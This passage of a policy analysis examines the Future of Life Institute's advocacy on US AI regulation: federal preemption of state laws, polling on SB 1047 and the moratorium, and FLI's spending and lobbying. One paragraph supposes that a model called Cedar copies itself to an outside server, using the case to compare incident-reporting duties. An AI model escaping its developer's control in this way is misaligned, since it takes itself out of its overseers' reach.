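The order also told White House advisers to write a proposal for Congress. They could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, most questions about data centres, or a state government's own use of AI. These exemptions did not apply to the lawsuits or the funding, so the order gave a state with a strict law on children's chatbots no assurance that the administration would leave it alone.

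An executive order cannot void a state law, as Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* when the draft leaked. A federal agency can override a state law only with power that Congress has given it. Otherwise a court has to strike the law down, so California could go on enforcing SB 53 unless the task force sued and won.

The task force's most prominent legal theory was that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. Courts have long held that the Constitution limits such burdens even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made this argument against state AI laws in September 2025. Bullock's commentary called it meritless against the laws named in the draft order, relying on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The court had upheld a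 California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. SB 53 looks safer still, since it puts the same duties on a developer in Texas as on one in San Francisco. The law firm Ropes & Gray was more cautious in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), but also thought the administration's theories could face significant obstacles in court.

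In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried another theory, voting to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and courts don't have to adopt that reading.

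The threat to broadband money was more effective than the legal arguments. According to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened. In Missouri, a broad liability bill met resistance because the state might have lost $900 million. States can argue that the president may not impose the funding condition by order because Congress declined to enact it. The Senate had removed a provision, proposed by Cruz, that tied state AI laws to the same broadband programme.

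Colorado shows how hard it is to measure the order's effect. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Polis signed a milder replacement before any court ruled. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) had reported in September, three months before the order, that Colorado's leaders were considering revisions to the act.

In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Fiefia planned to bring it back. This is probably the Utah legislation that FLI accused Sacks of trying to kill. FLI called it child safety legislation, but by Keith's description, child safety is at most part of the bill.

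Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Connecticut and Illinois passed AI laws in 2026. The order seems to have worked best in Republican-governed states, which had not yet passed frontier safety laws and had the most reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump. Those states had made opposition to the ban bipartisan in June 2025.

### Can FLI want a federal regulator and defend state laws?

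FLI asked Congress in 2023 and 2024 for a central federal authority to license the most capable models, but in 2025 it defended state legislatures' right to write their own rules. Supporters of preemption could fairly suspect that FLI prefers whichever government is more likely to regulate.

The two positions are compatible, though, because a federal regulator doesn't have to be the only authority. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft while state courts hear lawsuits over crashes. FLI would be inconsistent only if it wanted a strong federal standard but refused to let that standard replace any state law on the same subject.

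FLI has not settled whether it would accept preemption if there were strong federal standards. In October 2025 Kleinman said that states would have to fill the void until such standards existed, which implies that state frontier laws are a stopgap. In March 2026 he objected to preemption "without meaningful guardrails", which implies that he could accept it with them. But *Statement* (Jones 2026), the FLI page that carried his objection, also claimed that nobody except "Big Tech" thinks preemption is a good idea. And in its November newsletter, FLI wanted states to stay free to deal with job loss, surveillance and discrimination, which a federal license for frontier models would do little about.

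Kleinman's comparison with airlines, drug companies and sandwich shops, which he repeated in TIME, also supports a national standard more than state ones. Airlines and drug makers answer mainly to federal regulators, and Congress has displaced many state rules in both industries, while sandwich shops answer mainly to state and local inspectors.

The main rule in Bullock's *AI Federalism* is that the scope of preemption, meaning how much state law a federal standard replaces, should match the scope of the federal policy. If Congress required frontier developers to publish their safety practices and protected their whistleblowers, it could displace the corresponding sections of SB 53 and nothing else. If it regulated frontier safety comprehensively, it could displace all state laws on frontier safety. Congress would have no reason in either case to displace state laws on self-driving cars.

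He also wanted Congress to act step by step, on narrow kinds of law that it already understands. American governments divided authority over older technologies in this way. Cities regulated electricity first, and states took over from 1907. In 1935 Congress began regulating interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, because power plants could serve customers only a few miles away. Even the Airline Deregulation Act, which supporters of the ban liked to cite, let states make rules on damaged luggage and airport zoning.

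Supporters of quick preemption can reasonably argue, as Bullock partly concedes, that Congress legislates so rarely that it may never correct a bad mixture of state laws. They can also argue that early rules can lock an industry into a poor system. But for the same reason, Congress is also unlikely to strengthen a weak federal law after preempting state laws. Bullock therefore preferred short periods of preemption, perhaps two years. He thought three might be too long, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

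FLI's own 2024 plan would justify a great deal of preemption under Bullock's rule. He notes that federal law bars states from setting different requirements for medical devices, and that this broad preemption is proportional to a very intricate federal scheme. Bullock thinks FDA-style licensing is probably a bad idea for AI. But if Congress adopted FLI's version, with audits before release and the burden of proof on the developer, California's separate requirement that Cedar's developer publish a framework would add little safety. FLI would then have good reason to give up SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not Tennessee's ELVIS Act or a state law on hiring software.

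The best argument for keeping state frontier laws even then is that a federal regulator may not enforce its rules. A license is worth little if the president appoints officials who approve everything, and a state attorney general would be a useful backup.

### The proposals of 2026

The White House sent Congress its proposal on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws. FLI replied two days later with Kleinman's objection about guardrails. FLI took the order and the proposal together as an admission that Trump could not preempt the states without Congress.

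Lawmakers then made a more serious offer. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and the announcement persuaded Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to work with Jay Obernolte. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. A week later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a related model, Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw it from public use. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this a de facto licensing regime that the government had improvised without a law written for the purpose. In 2023 Aguirre had asked for federal power to halt the development of dangerous systems, but he presumably wanted Congress to define that power first.

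The table compares the 2026 texts with the original ban:

| Proposal | Federal duties for AI developers | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | None | Nearly all laws regulating AI, for ten years |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and audits for the largest developers | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years |
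| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties only for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | New duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Trahan's planned rewrite, November 2026 | Wider incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps build new models | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

The June draft would have given FLI much of what SB 53 lacked. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Cedar's developer ignored the audit rule for 30 days, it could owe $30 million, 30 times SB 53's maximum for a violation. The draft would also have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license auditors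 and set rules on their conflicts of interest. In 2024, FLI had left open how to stop auditors from pleasing the companies that pay them, and these provisions were a better answer than any state had given.

But the auditors could not have blocked a release. Bullock found it unclear what would happen if they judged a developer's precautions inadequate, because the draft clearly penalised companies only for things like failing to hire an auditor or withholding records. The draft also protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, so an employee who warned officials about a legal but dangerous project could still lose their job.

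Bullock thought this was the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier safety, but he opposed passing it as written because of the preemption clause. Courts usually look at what a state law does rather than how its drafters describe it. The Supreme Court once struck down part of a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state do. By the same reasoning, a court could void any state law that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model. Bullock expected the clause to preempt a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many laws on children's chatbots. He was more worried that the clause would also block any stricter laws states passed from 2027 to 2029.

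Other readers thought the clause was much narrower. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* disputed Bullock's reading and complained that the two sides did not agree on what deal was on offer. Obernolte and Trahan could have settled the dispute with one amendment. If the narrow reading was right, the draft would override little beyond the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Bullock called such an exchange "a very reasonable compromise".

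Consumer groups were less willing to trade. In a letter of 18 June (Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026), a coalition conceded that the draft had some worthwhile provisions but said Congress could pass them without preemption. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) quoted the coalition's alternative: "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating a different deal with the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it would combine preemption of some state laws with bills on children's online safety and deepfakes, close to the condition she had set in July 2025.

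It is unclear whether FLI supported the June draft. Aguirre had criticized Trump's executive order of that month on the grounds that voluntary frameworks were not enough. The draft would have addressed that complaint because its duties were binding, but it still fell far short of the license FLI had asked for.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors, or rules for the companies and people who use AI. This is close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock had recommended. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

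### After the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats a majority in both chambers from January 2027, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. FLI's *Media room* lists Kleinman's response to the Senate results, dated 5 November and titled "The pro-human movement is winning". FLI and its allies had adopted the name in March for a coalition of conservative and progressive groups that want limits on AI.

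On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor, so states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. This would answer FLI's objection almost completely, since no state would lose a stronger protection. But companies would get much less uniformity, because the strictest state could still set the rule for the rest. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, told a panel in December that the real question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach or not".

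Under a floor, courts would also have to decide which law is stronger. Suppose Congress required companies to report incidents within 72 hours but, like SB 53, counted the escape of a model's weights only if someone was hurt. Another state might require a report of every escape but allow 15 days. If Cedar copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody, the company would have to report it only to the state. If someone died, the federal report would be due sooner. A court that compared the two laws as a whole would have no obvious way to choose the stronger one, so Congress should specify that courts compare each duty separately.

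By the start of December 2026, Congress had not enacted any general preemption of state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the year's fight over the defence bill was about selling chips to China. Even with 56 seats, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and then Trump's signature. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill and had not yet agreed to Trahan's changes.

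## Did the public support the bills, as FLI said?

FLI regularly told lawmakers and reporters that voters agreed with it. When it published a poll on SB 1047 in July 2024, Aguirre said that "the vast majority of the public" supported rules of this kind, and in 2025 Kleinman cited Republican support for limits on AI when he welcomed SB 53. Polls from sponsors on the left and right have found majorities for more regulation of AI, so the general claim is right. The polls on particular bills are weaker evidence, because most respondents probably knew little about a bill before the pollster described it, and almost every poll sponsor had already taken a side.

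### SB 1047

The poll that FLI published came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for government oversight of AI and says its purpose is to "both gauge and shape public opinion". The American Prospect reported that the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a rival poll just before the final votes in August. The polling firm Bold Decision ran the rival poll, and *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, by Rosenblatt (2024), a partner at the firm, lists the questions.

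Two more polls followed in September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for a YouGov survey and published the results in *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who was sceptical of the bill, and published the answers in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

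| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Margin of error | Support | Oppose | Not sure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | ±5.2 points | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | ±3.1 points | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | ±3.1 points | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| AIPI and Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | ±3.5 points | 62% | 25% | about 13% |

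Support was 31 points lower in the Chamber's poll than in the July poll five weeks earlier, a gap several times either poll's margin of error. A margin of error covers only chance differences in who is sampled, not the wording of the question, which is the most likely reason for most of the gap.

In July, AIPI's respondents read that SB 1047 would require developers of advanced AI to test for safety and would hold them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions". They then read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents feared red tape, companies leaving, and damage to small and open-source developers.

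Respondents to Bold Decision's poll first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. The next question described SB 1047 as a law to create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". Respondents read that small startups could have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state, but they read no argument in favour of the bill.

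The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill. This is partly true, because the text at the time created a new state office and a penalty could reach tens of millions of dollars. But small startups fell far below the bill's $100 million cost threshold. Wiener complained that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Rosenblatt also wrote that voters expressed "great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs, but none of the five questions in his memo asked voters about that concern, which his own question had mentioned to them.

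The poll that AIPI worded with Ball is the best evidence of public opinion on SB 1047. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance, create a state board, and let the Attorney General sue. They then read Ball's argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and so concentrate power in the industry, followed by the supporters' argument. Ball's objection was more serious than the ones in July, but 62% of respondents still supported the bill, including 53% of Republicans.

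But support shrank as the survey went on. When respondents had to choose between longer arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After they learned which politicians, newspapers and experts were on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. This suggests that support could have fallen further in a long public campaign, although the questions were different, so the drop is not a clean measure of people changing their minds.

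### What FLI made of the July poll

Aguirre said the July results showed how "united" voters and tech workers were behind the bill. FLI's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) did not give the results by party, which appear in FLI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Democrats supported the bill by 71% to 10%, independents by 51% to 24% and Republicans by 44% to 33%, which is less than a majority.

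FLI's release highlighted tech workers, who supported the bill by 64% to 17%, but did not include the number AIPI had interviewed. If one in ten respondents worked in tech, the group had about 100 people and a margin of error of at least nine points, which is too large to tell whether their support really differed from the 58% among everyone else. In FLI's breakdown of the results, 23% of tech workers opposed one of the bill's central duties, testing large models for catastrophic capabilities, compared with 9% of other respondents.

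Aguirre also claimed that the poll confirmed that the opponents' campaign had had little effect. A single poll cannot show that without an earlier one to compare it with. In an AIPI poll in early August, support rose to 65%, but opposition also rose, to 25%.

The share of people who were unsure matters more than FLI acknowledged. Although 59% said they supported SB 1047, only 47% said their legislators should vote for it, while 38% were not sure. Respondents had just answered eight questions about particular parts of the bill. Asked about Newsom, 52% said he should sign the bill, 14% said he should veto it and 34% were not sure.

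YouGov asked the same thing in September and found 80% in favor of signing, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). But YouGov's respondents could only choose "sign it" or "reject it". If we leave out the people in AIPI's poll who were unsure, 52 of the remaining 66, or 79%, wanted Newsom to sign, so the missing option could account for the whole difference. The YouGov question was also one-sided, since it described the disasters the bill was meant to prevent and gave no argument against it, and most respondents did not live in California.

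Voters' answers about who should regulate AI also depended on the question. Bold Decision asked where policies for "safe and responsible development" of AI are best addressed, and voters preferred the federal level to the state level by 51% to 25%, with 24% unsure. A month later, AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only the federal government to act, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. A voter could consistently prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress did nothing.

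### The Moratorium

Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 registered voters in mid-May 2025, according to CCStartup's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act contains a very unpopular AI provision* (2025), a repost of a news report. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that 59% opposed adding a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Of all voters surveyed, 73% said both the states and the federal government should regulate AI.

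The same voters were asked about a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". 81% agreed, compared with the 59% who had opposed the provision itself. The wording may have raised agreement, since few people would say they want to force anyone to sit on the sidelines. When Common Sense Media publicised its petition to the Senate in June, it cited the 81% and not the 59%.

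TechNet, a trade group for technology companies that wanted preemption, replied with its own poll. Morning Consult interviewed 2,065 registered voters for TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) on 3 and 4 June, with a margin of error of two points. Voters had to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", and 71% chose the national policy. That share rose to 76% after they judged several statements about China, startups and the burden of state laws, nearly all written to favour a national policy.

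TechNet's poll did not let respondents choose both, as 73% had in Common Sense Media's poll, or answer "not sure." The bigger problem is that the ban then before the Senate contained no national policy, so voters who wanted one had no reason to support it. Most of TechNet's respondents also did not want to exclude the states entirely, since 70% agreed that national standards could still let states address their residents' concerns.

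The fairest and shortest poll question about the ban was whether people supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". YouGov put it to 763 people who had voted in 2024. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reported that 55% opposed the ban, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. The institute had criticised the ban, but its question contained no arguments and didn't mention children or the budget bill. Trump voters opposed the ban by a margin of more than 20 points.

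Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), from a survey of 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025, shows what happened when pollsters offered a middle option. The group opposed preemption, and its results do not name the polling firm. Asked about a bill to stop states from passing AI laws, 52% said states should be allowed to make their own and 35% said they should not. Then 1,529 of the respondents chose between two kinds of federal law:

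| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national standard, with no further state rules | 34% | 24% | 46% | 30% |
| A minimum national standard that states may add to | 53% | 61% | 38% | 60% |
| Not sure | 13% | 14% | 16% | 10% |

Most voters preferred a federal floor, which Trahan proposed a year later. But Republicans preferred a single standard, so they probably opposed the ban in May and June because it froze state laws without replacing them. FLI had the same objection, but some of its statements also implied that nobody outside the technology industry wanted preemption, when by this count about a third of voters did.

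### Support for AI rules in general

FLI surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Participants first read short descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI". According to FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed strong regulation. On superhuman AI, 64% said it should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, and only 5% wanted companies to develop it "as quickly as possible".

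Tegmark subtracted that last figure from 100% in FLI's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, published to launch a new open letter, where he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But people who did not choose the fastest option had not necessarily rejected a race. About 31% of respondents chose neither the fastest option nor a halt or ban, and some of them may have had no opinion. Tegmark could have cited the 64% who chose a halt or ban, which is a large majority and close to what another pollster had already found.

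Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reported that 67% favoured a temporary halt, until rules were stricter, to work on AI that does most tasks better than people. Another 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. Respondents were told that "some experts" had proposed the idea but were given no arguments against it, so a more balanced question might have produced less support.

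The University of Maryland's security studies centre, CISSM, did present the case against regulation in its survey, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress.

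Newer polls by organisations with no stake in a bill had similar results. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that registered voters thought by 80% to 19% that rules should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, in a Fox News poll of 1,002 people on 15–18 May 2026. In September, the AP-NORC Center found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. A Czech report on the same poll, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, gave the sample as more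 than 2,500 and added that most Republicans and most Democrats thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

These polls also help show how many Americans share the fear that drives FLI's work, that AI could end human life. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 30 September, reports in its headline that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In the October poll, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. People can worry about an outcome they think is unlikely, so both figures may be accurate, but an advocate who quotes only the first will leave the impression that most Americans expect a catastrophe.

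Demand Progress's survey also suggests that voters may see AI as a special case. For business in general, 61% of Republicans feared too much regulation and 25% feared too little. For AI, 24% feared too much and 62% feared too little.

### How much do voters care?

In July 2024, AIPI asked Californians whether they would vote differently if their state representative supported SB 1047. Of those asked, 47% said it would make no difference, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person and 16% more likely to vote against. Demand Progress asked a similar question about the ban in 2025 but did not offer "no difference" as an answer. In that poll, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported the ban, 30% said more likely and 25% were not sure. The threat to members of Congress looks much bigger in that poll, but many of its respondents would probably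 have chosen "no difference" if they could.

Even the question with the extra option probably overstates the effect, because survey respondents are thinking about one bill, whereas voters also consider prices, crime, immigration and the candidates. AIPI conceded in 2024 that AI was less salient than other political issues. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling group, found that 66% favoured more regulation and 12% favoured less. It also found that Americans increasingly wanted Congress to make AI a priority, but still ranked it behind inflation and the economy.

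California's legislators did not always follow the polls. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, conducted on 4–5 August 2024, found that 56% of voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it. Voters also thought, by 51% to 25%, that companies should not be able to black out parts of their public safety plans. By the end of the month, the Legislature had removed the division from the bill, and the final version let companies withhold trade secrets. This was reasonable, since hardly anyone outside Sacramento is likely to have had a settled view on the division.

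FLI could fairly have said that most voters in both parties wanted more regulation of AI, that Californians who heard both sides of SB 1047 favoured it by about 2.5 to 1, and that a ban on state laws with no federal rules in its place was unpopular even among Republicans. The polls do not show that voters had a view on compute thresholds or on who should bear the burden of proof for a license. They also do not show that many people would punish a politician who ignored their views, which helps to explain how Newsom could veto a bill with 62% support at little apparent risk.

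## What did FLI spend, and how much did its work change the outcome?

Most voters wanted more regulation of AI, but Congress passed little between 2023 and 2025. Technology companies spend far more on lobbyists than groups like FLI do, and people often attribute the outcome to the companies' greater wealth. But FLI is very rich for an advocacy group, and lobbying records omit most of its spending.

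Most of its wealth comes from one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made what FLI describes on its *Finances* page as a "major unconditional contribution". According to ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*, which republishes charities' tax data, FLI received $670.5 million in contributions that year, up from less than $500,000 in 2020. It lost about $214 million on selling assets in 2021 and 2022. It also gave $372.7 million to other charities in 2022, according to FLI's *2023 financial statement*. Its spending since then has been much smaller:

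| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | $9.9m | $8.4m | $26.7m |
| FLI's own programmes | $5.4m | $7.4m | $17.6m |
| Management | $1.0m | $1.6m | $1.9m |
| Total | $16.3m | $17.4m | $46.2m |

FLI gives no separate figure for its spending in the United States, and its own programmes include work on the European Union's AI Act and on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it spent $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy worldwide. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications alone, according to its *Financial Statements* for that year.

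### What the lobbying filings show

Lobbying firms must report to Congress every quarter how much each client paid them and which issues they lobbied on. FLI had lobbyists in Washington before the Pause letter. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists three people who worked on eight bills between about the end of 2020 and the summer of 2023. Nearly all of the bills were about science policy or the budgets of science agencies, and one became the CHIPS and Science Act. Several funded NIST, so FLI may have wanted money for NIST's work on AI risk.

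One of the three, Tony Samp, had been a senior policy adviser to Martin Heinrich, who later helped run the AI Insight Forums. This connection may have helped Tegmark get a seat at the second forum, but the Pause letter's fame is enough to explain the invitation.

FLI later hired Dentons. According to a second ProPublica page, the registration gives the subject only as "advocacy related to artificial intelligence policy issues", so it doesn't show which bills the lobbyists discussed. One lobbyist, Callie Fuselier, had worked for two Democratic senators, and another, Jordan Cooper, for a Secretary of Transportation. FLI's filings total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki. Even if FLI had paid all of it in 2025, it would have been less than 1% of that year's spending. A second firm, BG Advocacy of Los Angeles, registered to lobby for FLI in February 2026.

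The $450,000 understates what FLI spent to influence legislation. Congress.wiki lists only Dentons as a registrant, so the total probably leaves out the salaries of staff such as Van Beek. Under federal law, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for the client over three months. The total also excludes whatever FLI spent on SB 1047, because federal filings don't cover lobbying of state governments, which California and New York record in their own registers.

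### How much may a charity lobby?

Tax law sets a separate limit, and a charity can choose between two versions of it. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what the charity does. No statute defines that phrase. In 1955 a court accepted a share of just under 5%, but courts have not treated 5% as a fixed line. A charity can instead elect a numerical limit under section 501(h) of the tax code. If it spends $20 million a year on its charitable work, the formula allows:

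- 20% of the first $500,000, which is $100,000;
- 15% of the next $500,000, which is $75,000;
- 10% of the next $500,000, which is $50,000;
- 5% of the remaining $18.5 million, which is $925,000.

These add up to $1.15 million, but the law caps the total at $1 million. At most a quarter of that, or $250,000, may go to grassroots lobbying. A charity that spends $1.2 million on lobbying pays a 25% tax on the excess, or $50,000, and it can lose its tax exemption if it regularly goes more than 50% over the limit.

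A charity reaches the $1 million cap once its spending reaches $17 million. Under the formula, FLI's limit would have been about $966,000 in 2023 and $1 million in both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 limit was 2.2% of what FLI spent that year, so a charity of its size has a reason to stay with the vaguer test. Under that test, a 5% share would have allowed $2.3 million in 2025, with less certainty that the tax authorities would accept it.

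Neither FLI's accounts nor its finances page states which lobbying limit it follows or how much it spent on lobbying in total. Charities report both on Schedule C of their tax return, *Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities* (IRS, 2024), which is public. The Dentons fees would be well below either limit.

The definition of lobbying matters more for FLI than the spending limit does. Under the 501(h) rules, both direct and grassroots lobbying messages must express a view on a specific bill, and a grassroots message must also encourage people to act on it. FLI's letter on SB 1047 meets the first requirement, and its November 2025 newsletter appeal meets the second. The limit applies to what a message costs, not how many people receive it, so an email newsletter uses very little of it.

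Policy papers are harder to classify. *Turning Vision into Action* endorses bills by name and addresses its advice to the Senate, which looks like direct lobbying. But the rules exempt "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", even when it reaches a conclusion about a bill, if it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion. The paper gives reasons for its recommendations, so FLI could make a good case for the exemption, which would not cover a one-page letter asking for a yes vote.

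### Why an $8 million campaign may not count

In February 2026 FLI paid for "Protect What's Human", an $8 million advertising campaign. Combs describes two of the 60-second advertisements in *'Protect what's human'*. In one, the narrator asks whether children will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. The other praises the hands that built America and ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI". Megan Garcia, who sued Google and Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

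As Combs describes them, the advertisements name no bill. "Regulate AI" is a view on a subject, not on specific legislation, so under the 501(h) definitions FLI probably doesn't have to count any of the $8 million as lobbying. If the same campaign had told viewers to ask their senators to vote against a particular preemption bill, the spending would have been 32 times the grassroots limit. A stricter rule applies to mass advertising in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill. An advertisement can then count as lobbying if it takes a position on the general subject and either mentions the bill or urges viewers to contact lawmakers about the subject.

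The campaign would not appear in federal lobbying filings either, because they cover contacts with officials and not appeals to the public. Broadcasters, however, must keep records of advertisements on national political issues. The Federal Communications Commission's *Political Files* include an order and an invoice for airtime that FLI bought on the Washington station WJLA in autumn 2024. Adding up FLI's advertising would mean collecting such records station by station, and the total would still leave out most online advertising.

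This rule reasonably protects public debate, since charities would otherwise have to stay quiet about any subject that Congress might take up. But it also lets a wealthy charity spend far more on changing the politics of an issue than it may spend on asking for a vote, and FLI made good use of that freedom.

### What others spent

Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI spent about $1.8 million. OpenAI is the better comparison with FLI because Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. OpenAI's reported spending for 2024 was about four times the total in FLI's filings for the whole period. OpenAI had three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and Meta added 21 in 2025, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. Even the Data Center Coalition, a trade group with a narrow focus, spent $608,000 in the first nine months of 2025.

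More than 3,500 lobbyists, about a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists, reported work on AI issues in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). The count includes work on data centres and driverless cars, and not all of the lobbyists opposed regulation. The trackers name six people who have worked on FLI's Dentons account.

The Center for AI Policy, which worked only on catastrophic risk, had a larger lobbying operation than FLI. It reported $531,720 in lobbying spending between the start of 2024 and mid-2025, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures. It used three people on its own staff and no outside firm.

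The industry can also spend money to elect or defeat candidates, which FLI, as a charity, cannot legally do. The industry's group for this, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, who was running for Congress. A legislator who angers Leading the Future may face millions of dollars of attacks before the next election, a greater threat than the bad publicity they risk by ignoring FLI's advertisements.

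FLI's spending on public persuasion was much closer to that of its opponents. The Meta-backed group American Edge said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the Moratorium, and FLI spent eight times as much on one campaign the following winter. FLI's campaign came too late to affect any of the bills of 2023 to 2025.

### Would the results have been different without FLI?

FLI almost certainly did not change the outcome on federal licensing. Its proposals were more detailed than most, and its demand for a power to halt development was unusual, but Senator Blumenthal, Bengio and Russell were already arguing for licenses in July 2023. Schumer's group instead mainly asked for emergency spending on research and testing standards, along with new transparency rules, according to Fortune (2024). Senator Rounds defended the spending as a way to compete with other countries and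 improve Americans' lives.

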